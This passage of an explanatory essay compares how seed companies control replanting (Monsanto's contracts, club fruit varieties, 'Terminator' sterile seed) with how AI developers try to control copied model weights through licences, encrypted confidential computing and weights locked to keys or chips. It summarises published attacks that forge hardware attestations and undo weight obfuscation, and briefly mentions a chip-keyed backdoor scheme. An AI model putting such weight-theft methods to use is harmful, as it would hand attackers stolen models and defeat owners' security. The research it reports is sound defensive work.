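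Lim concluded that seed companies would now have to license seed instead of selling it. Freeman Rosenzweig disagrees, arguing that Bowman lost because Monsanto had never sold the beans he grew, and that *Lexmark* didn't change that. She seems right about replanting, which is what seed companies care about most. But *Lexmark* matters for conditions on the purchased seed itself. If a farmer breaks his agreement by reselling an unopened bag, Monsanto can probably sue him for breach of contract but can't use the patent against the buyer until the buyer plants the seed. The law professor Rantanen notes that the Court also left open what rights a patent owner keeps when it licenses a product without selling it.

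### Club varieties

Some fruit breeders avoid patent exhaustion by licensing their plants instead of selling them. International Fruit Genetics, a Californian grape breeder, kept ownership of its patented vines and authorised a grower to raise them and sell only the grapes. In a case described by Freeman Rosenzweig, a third party sold cuttings from such vines. A federal court found in 2018 that exhaustion was no defence, because the breeder had licensed the vines and never sold them.

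The owner of a "club variety" of fruit chooses a limited number of growers, decides how much each may plant, and requires them to send the fruit through one marketing organisation, which sells it under a trademark. The University of Minnesota's Minneiska apple, for example, is sold as SweeTango, mostly through a growers' cooperative called Next Big Thing. The growers pay royalties and cannot sell where they like, but the limit on planting helps keep the price up.

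A club's marketer can detect cheating because it knows how many trees each grower has and roughly how much fruit they should bear. Monsanto could not do this with soybeans, which are sold in a bulk market where nobody asks who grew them. A grower who grafts extra trees has to explain the extra fruit or sell it without the trademarked name that makes it valuable. The trademark can also outlast the patent. The arrangement depends on the marketer controlling how the fruit reaches customers, so it is much weaker in a country where the owner has no marketer and no registered rights.

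### Licences that may license nothing

Developers of open-weight models set varying licence conditions. IntuitionLabs (2026) counted eight major vendors as of September 2026 and found that none of their model families had identical licensing. Some models from the French company Mistral need a separate licence for any commercial supply, however small the business. Meta has required developers who build on its Llama models to start the new model's name with "Llama". Many licences also ban harmful uses, such as fraud or harassment. Companies that keep their weights private and sell access to their models impose similar terms, and usually ban customers from training competing models on the answers.

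Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts may enforce few of these terms. Ordinary open-source software licences work because the programmer owns the copyright, so anyone who copies the program needs permission. The licence gives that permission on conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses it and infringes the copyright. If model weights have no copyright, as Henderson and Lemley think likely, nobody needs permission to copy them and the developer has none to withdraw.

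The developer can still claim that the user broke a contract. American courts usually enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, as on Meta's official download page for Llama, but usually not terms that are only posted on a website. Even if the user clicked, federal law may override the claim, which lawyers call preemption. Contracts depend on state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. If Congress left something free to copy, a company may not be able to restrict copying through a standard-form contract.

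Courts disagree about how far contract terms can control copying. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and it was trying to control their reproduction, which is a matter for copyright. In 2024 a judge in California, William Alsup, rejected a similar claim by the social network X against a company that collected and sold its users' public posts, objecting that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system."

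The main authority on the other side is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which another appeals court enforced a database's non-commercial licence against a buyer who had ignored it. The court reasoned that copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the two rights aren't equivalent. Many courts have followed *ProCD*, and a developer who sued in one of them over a licence that the defendant had clicked to accept would have a reasonable case.

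Henderson and Lemley expect courts to enforce some terms more readily than others. Bans on training competitors are the most vulnerable, partly because the developers themselves trained on other people's work and defend this as fair use. A developer who enforced such a ban through copyright could also face a defence of copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a court accepted that defence against a software licence that barred the customer from competing for 99 years. Courts usually enforce requirements to pay, and they are more likely to uphold bans on fraud or impersonation because these protect the public and don't simply restrict copying.

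Their argument is a prediction, and because courts disagree, it could fail in much of the country. The argument also matters less for a developer who keeps the weights, since that developer can close a customer's account without first asking a judge whether its terms are valid. OpenAI did this in 2024 to a developer who used its model to imitate a presidential candidate. A developer who has published the weights can't cut off users this way.

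### The stranger who finds the file

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that forbids commercial use, and Anna clicks to accept it. She posts the file on another website without the licence, and Ben downloads it there and uses it to start a business. The developer may be able to sue Anna if her licence forbade sharing, but she may have no money, and the loss would be hard to prove. Ben never accepted the licence, so it doesn't bind him as a contract. If the number of people holding the file doubles ten times, as in the earlier calculation, the developer has a contract with only one of 1,024 people.

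Many open licences are meant to let people share, so Anna's sharing is not itself a breach. They often require her to pass on the same conditions, but that requirement also depends on her promise, or on a copyright that may not exist. Courts have occasionally let conditions bind later recipients of a physical object or a piece of software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would do so for AI, where the company probably has no property right to attach the conditions to. Terms of use for closed models have the same gap, because a competitor that trains on answers a customer posted online has not agreed to those terms.

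Ben is in much the same position as Bowman at the grain elevator. Both got their copies from an intermediary who imposed no conditions, and in both cases the owner's contract bound only someone else. Monsanto won against Bowman because it also had a patent, which applies even to people who have never heard of the agreement. In *Monsanto v. Scruggs* (2006), it also won against farmers who had bought its seed from an authorised dealer, never signed anything and replanted the harvest.

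| Who holds the copy | Agreed to the terms? | What the owner can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer who signed Monsanto's agreement | Yes | Contract and patent |
| Farmers in *Scruggs* | No | Patent, once they plant |
| Bowman, with elevator beans | Not for those beans | Patent, once he plants |
| Company refilling a Lexmark cartridge | No | No patent claim after the sale |
| Developer who clicked to accept a model licence | Yes | Contract, if the court will enforce that term |
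| Developer who downloaded a re-uploaded model | No | Probably nothing, unless weights have copyright |

In March 2023, Meta sent notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act asking websites to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Some recipients contested the notices while the model continued to spread, and Meta eventually gave up.

California has tried to support licences with legislation. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative systems to make their licensees preserve a hidden marking in AI-generated content. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled the marking must revoke the licence within 96 hours, after which the law forbids the licensee to use the system. This statutory ban avoids some of the doubts about private contracts, but the Act may not cover someone who found the file and never took a licence. Henderson and Lemley would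 prefer laws that prohibit particular harmful uses, whoever the user is and however they got the model.

### Enforcement so far

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite obvious violations. The San Francisco city attorney, rather than a developer, sued website owners who had used open image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Developers may have been reluctant to sue because winning could hurt them. Those that collect training data from other people's websites benefit if courts refuse to enforce website terms, and a successful suit over their own terms would help the website owners who are suing them.

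Disputes since then have done little to test this point. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by Fastcase, a legal-research company, against Alexi, which had licensed its database of court decisions. Fastcase alleges that Alexi broke the licence by using the data to train and run a competing AI product. Alexi denied any breach. The case concerns data, and Alexi had signed the licence, so a win for Fastcase would reveal little about whether a licence binds people who never signed it. Meta has also sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small open-source project for language models. The dispute may be about the Llama licence, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, but the full claims are not public.

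Publicity can work faster than a lawsuit. In March 2026 Cursor, a coding company valued at close to $50 billion, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* recounts that an independent developer discovered the connection within hours from the responses of Cursor's service. Cursor's co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it. Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership", so no court had to consider the licence.

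Moonshot made its terms stricter for the next model, Kimi K3. Under a clause quoted by the programmer Willison, a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

This clause is closer to a fruit club than to Monsanto's agreement, because it focuses on those who bring the product to market. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Providers have to advertise, so Moonshot can find them without inspecting anyone's machines, and the large ones have revenue to lose. But Moonshot lacks a club's control over the route to customers, and the clause doesn't cover a company that runs K3 only for its own staff.

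## Making seed that cannot be replanted

Vernon Bowman could replant beans from the grain elevator for eight seasons because nothing in the beans prevented it. To stop him, Monsanto had to find him, examine his planting and sue him. In March 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi cotton-seed company, received a US patent on a way to avoid such disputes. They proposed to engineer seeds that would grow into a normal crop, but the crop's own seeds would not germinate.

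Biologists call this kind of engineered limit a genetic use restriction technology, or GURT. The inventors named theirs the Technology Protection System, but it is better known as "Terminator", the name its opponents gave it. No company has ever sold seed that contains a GURT.

### One seed through two generations

The 1998 patent *Control of plant gene expression*, by Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, starts with a gene that kills the embryo inside a seed. The preferred gene comes from soapwort and produces saporin, a protein that stops a cell from making any other proteins. The inventors attach this gene to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that determines when and where a gene is active. The promoter comes from cotton and works only in the last stage of seed formation. A plant with just these two parts would grow normally and bear normal-looking seeds with dead embryos.

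Almost any graduate student in molecular biology could make such a plant, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology* (1999), an expert paper for a UN conservation treaty. But the plant would be useless, because the seed company could not multiply it either. The other parts of the invention keep the lethal gene inactive until the company has grown all the seed it wants to sell:

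1. A blocking sequence, an extra piece of DNA between the promoter and the lethal gene, prevents the promoter from switching the gene on.
2. A recombinase, an enzyme that cuts DNA at specific sites, can remove the block, which has one of these sites at each end.
3. A repressor, a protein that attaches to the DNA beside the recombinase gene, stops the plant from making the recombinase.
4. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to the repressor so that it can no longer attach to the DNA.

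The inventors put the gene for the repressor inside the block. Once the recombinase has cut the block out, the cell cannot make any more repressor, so the system is less likely to switch off again.

The company grows a cottonseed's ancestors without tetracycline, so all of them are fertile. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in tetracycline. The repressor comes off the DNA, the cells make recombinase, and the recombinase cuts out the block. This joins the lethal gene to its promoter, but the gene stays off for now because the embryo has already matured and the promoter is inactive.

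The farmer sows the seed, and the plant grows, flowers and produces cotton as usual. As the plant's own seeds finish forming, the promoter becomes active and the embryos die. The farmer can still sell the fibre and have the seeds crushed for oil, but any seeds he plants will not grow.

The treatment has to reach one particular layer of cells in the seedling's growing tip, because the plant's seeds descend from that layer. If the recombinase works only elsewhere in the seedling, the plant's seeds will be fertile.

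Oliver and colleagues also describe a version that needs no chemical. The company crosses two engineered parents, one with the blocked lethal gene and the other with a recombinase that becomes active when the seed germinates. Experts for the Convention on Biological Diversity saw little point in this version, since a company that can cross a crop on a commercial scale can already sell ordinary hybrids.

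### When the chemical keeps the plant alive

The British company Zeneca had already applied for a patent on a design that worked the other way round. As Oliver and colleagues summarise it, a chemical switches on the repressor, which blocks a gene that disrupts the plant's growth. The plant grows normally while it receives the chemical, but without it the repressor switches off and the plant's development fails.

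When treatment misses a seed in Delta and Pine Land's design, the seed stays fertile and the company loses control of it, whereas in Zeneca's design the farmer loses any plant that treatment misses. A company concerned mainly with revenue has good reason to prefer Delta and Pine Land's, because farmers won't pay for seed that may die in the field.

Zeneca's design is better for containment. A plant that strays beyond the field gets no chemical, so it should die without anyone having to find it. The inventors proposed the design for this purpose and to stop grain from sprouting before harvest. It could fail if a mutation disabled the disrupting gene, because the mutant could live without the chemical and would leave more offspring than its neighbours. Farmers would also depend on the chemical while the crop was growing, so if a war or bankruptcy interrupted the supply, they could lose that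 year's harvest as well as the next year's seed.

### Limiting a trait instead of a variety

Both designs restrict the use of the whole plant, so biologists call them variety-level GURTs, or V-GURTs. A trait-specific GURT, or T-GURT, restricts only the use of an added trait, such as resistance to an insect. Farmers can replant their harvest, but the new crop lacks the trait unless they pay for it again.

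The Convention on Biological Diversity's experts describe two ways to make a trait depend on a chemical treatment. In one, the plant deletes the gene for the trait when the second generation germinates, unless someone has treated it with the company's chemical. In the other, every generation keeps the gene, but it stays dormant until the farmer applies an activator and becomes dormant again when the plant forms pollen and eggs. The second method would let a farmer pay for insect resistance only in years when he expected it to be worth the money.

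| Design | What the chemical does | What happens without it | Can the farmer replant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta and Pine Land (V-GURT) | Makes the next generation sterile | Seed stays fertile | No |
| Zeneca (V-GURT) | Keeps the plant growing | Plant fails | Only with the chemical |
| Trait deletion (T-GURT) | Preserves the trait | Trait disappears | Yes, without the trait |
| Trait activation (T-GURT) | Switches the trait on | Trait stays dormant | Yes, and can buy the activator again |

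The experts much preferred the activated trait (T-GURT). A V-GURT restricts the use of an entire variety, including all the work farmers and breeders did before the company added one gene. With a T-GURT, a public institute could breed the dormant trait into local varieties, and the company could charge poor farmers less for the activator. But the dormant gene still spreads through pollen and seed, so a T-GURT does little for containment. The company also earns money from it only while it controls the activator, since farmers could otherwise buy the same chemical from another manufacturer.

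A V-GURT would protect a variety more strongly than any legal right available to breeders. A patent covers only a new invention, lasts about twenty years, and works only if the owner finds infringers and sues them. A V-GURT could go into any variety, old or new, and would never expire. It would also in effect cancel the right to save seed that Congress gave farmers in 1970, without any change in the law. Companies would still need patents to protect their varieties from each other, because a skilled competitor could reconstruct a variety without the lethal gene.

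### How many missed seeds are too many?

The recombinases available in 1999 often cut out only about 90 to 95 percent of their targets. The Convention on Biological Diversity's experts concluded that every bag of treated seed would still contain many fertile seeds, and that seed companies would find this unacceptable.

Suppose that a fraction f of the seeds a farmer buys escape treatment, and that each plant bears k seeds. After one harvest he has

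fertile seeds per seed bought = f × k.

If f × k is more than 1, the farmer's harvest contains more fertile seeds than he bought, and he could in principle replace the whole purchase. For soybeans, k was about 81 in the earlier calculation, so if f is 5 percent, f × k is about 4. A bag of 140,000 seeds would produce 7,000 fertile plants, which would bear 567,000 fertile beans, enough to plant four acres.

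Those beans would be mixed with almost 11 million dead ones that look the same, so to get a full acre of plants the farmer would have to sow twenty times the normal amount, or about 17 bushels. At $11 a bushel this would cost $187, roughly twice the price of a new bag. That would be too expensive for his whole farm, but he would need to do it on only one acre. The plants that came up would all be descendants of missed seeds, with the block still in place, and their seeds would all be fertile. That acre would supply 81 acres the next year, for little more than $2 of beans per acre.

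So even if nineteen in twenty seeds are sterile, every farmer who buys a bag also gets the means to stop buying.

Pushing f × k below 1 doesn't solve this, because the descendants of the missed seeds multiply at the full rate. After n harvests, the farmer has f × kⁿ fertile seeds for each one he bought. The calculation is different if the treatment works but the lethal gene fails at random in a fraction f of the next generation's seeds. The survivors still carry the active gene, which kills most of their offspring, so the number of fertile seeds is multiplied by f × k at every harvest, and the line dies out if f × k is less than 1. The table assumes that farmers replant everything.

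| Share of seeds that stay fertile | Fertile seeds per seed bought, after one harvest | After two, if treatment missed them | After two, if the lethal gene fails at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 | 328 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.81 | 66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 0.007 |

If 1 percent of seeds are missed, the company gains about one extra season before the fertile line overtakes the original purchase. If the lethal gene instead fails at random in 1 percent of seeds, the fertile line shrinks. For soybeans, it shrinks as long as the failure rate is below 1 in 81, or about 1.2 percent.

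Containment is even harder because so many seeds are planted. At the same seeding rate, American farmers would sow about 11 trillion soybeans on 77 million acres. If treatment missed one seed in a billion, about 11,000 would remain fertile. Most of their harvest would become animal feed or oil, and soybeans rarely survive in the wild, but the same failure rate could matter a great deal for a grass or a tree.

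### What anyone has shown to work

In 1999 the Convention on Biological Diversity's experts had no working V-GURT or T-GURT to study. The patent described how to build the parts and put them into tobacco and cotton, but it described tests of the complete system as future work.

Melvin Oliver, the government biologist who led the project, later said he had completed this work. *Terminator Genes*, a 2003 article by Wright and Clark in the magazine *Discover*, reports his claim to have shown in 2000 that the system blocked germination in 100 percent of tobacco seed. However, *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a scientific review by Stockdale and Millwood (2023), describes a tobacco test in which the recombinase cut out the block but the seeds were not sterile. The cotton promoter apparently worked poorly in tobacco, and the plants made too little saporin. The developers then moved to a simpler design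 but provided no data on whether its seeds were sterile.

Oliver and the reviewers may have had different experiments in mind. But his figure comes from a magazine interview that gives no count of seeds or plants, and the review does not show the crucial last step working. In 2003 Delta and Pine Land's vice president Harry Collins admitted that moving the system into cotton had not been easy, especially since the company wanted a trigger other than tetracycline. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the company had a finished product that only politics kept off the market.

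The experts had anticipated such difficulties. Engineers at the time could not choose where in the plant's DNA a new gene would land, and its position affected how strongly it worked. Plants also sometimes silence inserted genes, and weather can change which genes are active. If an ordinary engineered trait such as insect resistance fails, the crop is less protected, but if a GURT fails, the seed may stay fertile or the crop may not come up. The trigger was also hard to choose. Heat was a poor option because a few hot days could sterilise the company's own seed crop. A chemical had to enter the plant easily, break down in the soil, harm nothing else and cost little, and none then available met all these requirements.

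Biologists now have better recombinases and promoters, which Stockdale and Millwood think could make the original idea work. They see most promise in crops that growers multiply from cuttings or other plant parts, such as switchgrass and poplar. Technical difficulty therefore explains the lack of a product less well now than it did in 2003.

### The campaign against "Terminator"

The patent might have attracted little notice without the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a small campaign group now called ETC Group. Zeneca and others had already published similar ideas without much reaction. RAFI had a memorable name for the technology and an obvious target in Monsanto, which had moved quickly to buy Delta and Pine Land and was already unpopular for forbidding farmers to save its seed.

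The campaigners explained Terminator by comparing it to hybrid corn. In *Breeding confusion*, a history of how people have talked about hybrid seed, Curry (2023) quotes RAFI's Pat Mooney and a co-author calling hybrid corn "a biological weapon to keep farmers from saving" seed. They presented Terminator as the next such weapon, which would work in crops that companies could not easily hybridise. Curry argues that such comparisons were politically effective but left many people unable to tell hybrid seed from genetically modified seed.

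The main objection was about people who could not afford to buy seed every year. According to Wright and Clark, more than a billion people in developing countries relied on saved seed. Mooney told them that companies would attach the device to every other improvement, so farmers who could not pay would be left with outdated varieties. He argued that subsidies would not solve the problem because farmers would have no seed if the foreign aid stopped.

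Supporters replied that nobody would have to buy the seed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's experts thought this reply depended on farmers having real alternatives. Some governments lent money only to farmers who adopted an approved package of seed and chemicals. A few companies were buying up much of the seed trade, and public breeding programmes, which had often provided the alternative, were losing their funding. The experts doubted that companies would design such varieties for subsistence farmers, who had so little money to spend. They worried more about farmers who grew partly for their families and partly for sale. These farmers might buy the new seed, leaving their neighbours with a smaller supply of good seed to exchange and cross with local varieties.

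Some farmers might also plant sterile grain without knowing it. The Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, a network of public research centres, raised this danger in October 1998, when it decided to keep any system for preventing germination out of its breeding material. Someone who plants grain bought in a market, as Bowman did, would lose a season's work if it was sterile. This is a realistic concern in poor countries. During a food shortage in southern Africa in 2002, many governments refused genetically modified food aid unless the donors milled it first, because they expected people to plant some of it. Milling reliably makes grain sterile, and anyone can see that grain has been milled.

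### Promises and bans

India was one of the first countries to act. Its government banned the technology in 1998, according to *Farmer-suicide in India*, and a 2001 law on plant varieties also prohibited it. In 1999 Monsanto publicly promised not to commercialise sterile seed, and it dropped its plan to buy Delta and Pine Land. The campaigner Vandana Shiva remained suspicious and has repeatedly accused Monsanto of scheming to introduce Terminator seed, though she has also acknowledged that the company did not use it in India.

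The promise did not bind Delta and Pine Land. "We never stopped," Collins said of its work in 2003. The company hoped to put the device into cotton and to license it for wheat, rice and soybeans. Monsanto had promised not to sell the technology, but acquired it when it finally bought the company in 2007.

The most widely cited restriction is *Agricultural biological diversity*, a decision made in 2000 by the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity. It recommends that governments not approve GURT products for field tests until "appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". It also recommends against commercial use until strictly controlled assessments have examined the effects on ecology, farmers, food security and health. Governments reaffirmed the decision at a meeting in Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006, and ETC Group's *Terminator* (2007) reports that they also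 strengthened it.

Many people call this decision a moratorium, but it is a recommendation that governments can lawfully ignore. It sets conditions rather than a permanent ban, and it does not restrict laboratory research. It also invites governments to study whether V-GURTs could help limit gene flow. The United States, where the technology was invented, has never joined the convention. The decision still gave companies a strong reason to avoid V-GURTs, because a seed company that sells worldwide would need approval from many of the governments that had adopted it. The convention's members have since retired several paragraphs of the decision, but not the one on testing and sale.

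Brazil went further with its 2005 biosafety law, which bans the commercialisation of "any form" of GURT. Read literally, that includes the trait-specific designs that leave farmers free to replant.

The 1998 patent has expired and no longer prevents anyone from using the design. The Convention on Biological Diversity's experts had warned that cancelling the patent would be a poor way to stop the technology. A patent only lets its owner exclude competitors, so removing it could have helped sterile seed spread. A government that wanted to stop the technology needed a law on seeds or biosafety, such as Brazil's.

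### The defenders' case

Oliver defended the device mainly on safety grounds. He told Wright and Clark that he and his colleagues wanted to make sure engineered genes would not spread into other plants. Pollen from a treated plant carries the active lethal gene along with the engineered trait. If that pollen fertilises a weed or a neighbour's crop, the resulting seed dies and the trait goes no further.

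A neighbour who saves seed would lose whatever part of it the pollen had fertilised. In rice and wheat this is usually well under 1 percent, but in canola it can be much more. The Convention on Biological Diversity's experts compared the damage to that caused by weedkiller drifting across a boundary. They thought it very unlikely that sterility would spread through wild plants, because a gene that kills every seed it enters cannot accumulate. Who pays for the lost seed would depend on whether the neighbour could show where the pollen came from.

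EcoNexus (2005), a group critical of the technology, conceded that V-GURTs were the only containment method claimed to stop genes from escaping through both pollen and seed. But it insisted that any such method must be 100 percent reliable, a standard no biological device could meet. Whether that standard is appropriate depends on the gene. A gene that gives a wild grass a large advantage may need only one fertile seed to become established, while a rare escape of a gene that changes petal colour may not matter.

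Defenders also argued that sterile seed would encourage investment in crops that farmers can replant, and Moscona's results on seed patents support the general argument. Collins went further, suggesting that it could attract investment to neglected crops in poor countries, such as pearl millet and cassava. This is less convincing, because companies invest where farmers can pay, and sterile seed would not make poor farmers richer. Cassava is an especially odd choice because farmers grow it from stem cuttings, which a lethal gene in the seed would not affect.

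Both sides could use the comparison with hybrid corn. Defenders could point out that American corn farmers had done well buying new seed every spring. Opponents could reply that a replanted hybrid still grows, so a farmer who can't afford new seed gets a poor harvest instead of none, and he can also breed from it. Sterility itself gives a farmer little beyond fewer stray plants to remove the following year, so a company would have to combine it with a trait good enough to make up for the seed he could no longer save. Farmers in rich countries might well have accepted that, as they accepted Monsanto's contracts.

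### Did its origin discredit it as a safety measure?

A common view is that sterile seed could have become a useful safety device if companies had not first presented it as a way to make money. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (George, Danciu and colleagues, 2024) lends this some support. It says that companies promoted GURTs mainly to protect intellectual property in foreign markets, which contributed to a "firestorm" of opposition, and suggests that the episode may have made the industry wary of built-in containment in general.

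The later history of containment research also fits this view. When the European Union funded Transcontainer, a three-year project to develop plants whose fertility could be switched on and off, ETC Group accused it of developing a new generation of suicide seeds "under the guise of biosafety". In Brazil, the ban delayed a field trial of an engineered eucalyptus that its developers believed to be sterile, as Brunner (2010) reports. The ban was meant to protect farmers, but the trial posed little threat to them because growers commonly plant eucalyptus as clones instead of from saved seed.

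But the inventors had proposed containment before the protests. Their patent, which they applied for in the mid-1990s, lists preventing the escape of crops among its uses, as did Zeneca's earlier design. The public still had reason to be sceptical. The name Technology Protection System did not suggest an environmental measure, and Delta and Pine Land had chosen the design in which any seed missed by the treatment stays fertile, which was worse for containment.

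Most of the objections would have applied whatever the motive. A farmer who can't replant his harvest is in the same position whether the company sterilised it for profit or for safety. ETC Group made this point about Transcontainer when it argued that the new systems could still function as Terminator. Doubts about reliability don't depend on the motive either.

Containment methods that never threatened saved seed offer a better test. If the origin of GURTs were the main obstacle, some of these methods should have succeeded. Yet Stockdale and Millwood found that no biological confinement system had come into wide use after nearly three decades of engineered crops. The same is largely true of engineered microbes, which farmers don't save. George and colleagues give several reasons. Researchers have done little testing outside the laboratory, and they don't agree on whether success means no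 escape or a tolerable amount. American regulators have set few precedents, so a company can't tell whether adding containment would make approval easier or harder. The extra engineering costs money, and customers may see no benefit.

*Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* notes that GURTs are also expensive, need a chemical treatment, make the crop harder to propagate, and usually rely on a toxin gene. It reports no known evidence that the toxins harm people, but says they are likely to add to the controversy. There are often simpler ways to contain a crop. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend considering a different organism, or no release, before anyone develops the engineered plant.

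Developing sterile seed to protect revenue probably hurt the politics of containment more than its commercial prospects, which were already poor. It drew opponents who might not have cared about a sterile tree, and they won laws broad enough to cover one. A developer that had started with plantation trees would have had fewer farmers to reassure, but it would still have had to persuade people that the trees would stay sterile for decades. The Brazilian ban delayed the long field trials needed to show that.

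## Making copied weights unusable

Sterile seed would have restricted reuse no matter who planted it, but an ordinary weight file has no built-in restriction. Once a thief gets the file past the owner's egress limit, it works as well for him as for the owner. Developers have three ways to change this. They can encrypt the weights so that only approved machines can decrypt them, alter the weights so that they work only with a secret key or a particular chip, or train a model before publishing it so that it resists learning forbidden tasks.

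| Method | What a copier gets with the file | What he needs to remove the limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption for approved machines | Nothing usable | The decryption key, or a way to pass off an unprotected machine as an approved one | A few percent of speed, if well configured |
| Weights locked to a key or chip | A model that performs badly | The key, or enough clues in the altered weights to undo the changes | Special hardware, or extra work for a protected processor |
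| Training against misuse | A working model that refuses some requests | Ordinary AI hardware and sometimes fewer than a hundred examples | Sometimes much of the model's ability |

### Weights that only approved machines can decrypt

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's own operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this could protect weights (Pattern Labs is an AI security company):

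1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a key service, a separate system that releases it only under set conditions.
2. The machine that will run the model starts a protected area, and its hardware computes a digital summary of the software loaded there.
3. The hardware signs the summary with a secret key of its own. The signed statement is an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the summary with that of the approved software. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can open.
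5. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Someone who steals only the encrypted file cannot use the weights, but they can keep the file in case they later get the key or somebody breaks the encryption.

NVIDIA promotes this as a way for developers to run secret models on customers' machines. Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* describes how Google was previewing its Gemini models on customers' premises with NVIDIA's protection in April 2026. IT-Online reports that the protection also covers "sensitive code" in the models.

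Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. Chrapek and Copik (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026) found a loss of about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software. Both work for Confidential.ai, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a similar range for the B300, 1 to 7.5 percent. All these figures are below the 10 to 20 percent that Jain and colleagues gave.

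Confidential computing hardly slows the calculations themselves. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands that the main processor sends them. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing made each step 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Badly configured software can still lose 30 to 40 percent of its performance, and training loses 10 to 13 percent.

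More seriously, an attacker may be able to forge the attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 to build a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's processors encrypt this traffic, but they encrypt the same data the same way each time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the secret key on which Intel's attestations depend. With that key, they made unprotected machines pass as protected ones, even in NVIDIA's checks. They were not trying to steal weights, but a key service that accepted such a forgery would send the decryption key to the attacker, who would then have a perfect working copy.

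According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not fix its current processors with an update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks too. Excluding them is reasonable for a cloud company's guarded data centre, but it leaves a serious gap on a customer's own premises, where the person the owner of the weights is worried about may have access to the server room. Some services now accept only processors in places known to be secure, but the owner then has to trust whoever guards the building.

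Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could also get the weights without breaking the hardware, by taking over the right administrator account and editing a policy to give himself permission to decrypt them. Unencrypted copies may also remain from training, unless the owner destroys them or also trains the model in a protected area.

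### Locking weights to a key or a chip

Phones and laptops often have a small protected processor, but it is too slow to run a large model. Some developers therefore disguise the weights, so that a fast, unprotected chip can do most of the work without holding the true numbers. Suppose that W is a table of weights and X is the data passing through it, so the device needs to calculate XW. The protected processor could keep a secret random table R and give the fast chip only W + R. It would then correct the result:

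X(W + R) − XR = XW.

This hides W well, but the protected processor has to calculate XR, which takes as much work as calculating XW. That defeats the purpose of using the fast chip, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Practical schemes use simpler disguises that the protected processor can undo quickly, but these leave clues about W.

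One such scheme, ArrowCloak, multiplies each column of weights by a secret number, adds a multiple of one secret column, and shuffles the results. Its designers argued that undoing this was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that the argument didn't hold and broke the scheme. Because every disguised column contains a multiple of the same secret column, they could find and remove it with standard algebra. They then matched what remained to the public model from which the owner had made the private one. Without the key or any queries to the original models, they rebuilt classification models that gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs.

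Making the disguise more complicated helped, but it increased the protected processor's workload. Zhou and colleagues found a weakness shared by ArrowCloak and several similar schemes. They proposed a stronger disguise but tested it only against their existing attack, not against one designed to defeat the new disguise.

Both attacks were on fairly small models fine-tuned from public ones. A developer that trains a model from scratch gives an attacker no public model to use as a reference, so these schemes might protect its weights better. This will remain uncertain until someone seriously tries to break them on such a model.

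Other locks rely on the AI chip itself. *LLA* (2025) alters the weights so that the model gives good answers only on a chip that holds the right key, and reports a negligible effect on speed and power use. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to perform well only when each input comes with a signal derived from one device's physical fingerprint, though a thief who recorded the signal might be able to supply it on another machine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme approach, which is to burn the weights permanently into a chip. The customer would then never receive a file of the weights, but the owner would still have one to guard and could not update chips already sold.

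Keeping the key secret doesn't always protect the weights. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers recovered key information for HPNN, an early lock, from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the device. An attacker can also work out the weights from electrical signals that chips give off. In one set of designs, hiding these signals increased a combined measure of chip area and delay about fivefold.

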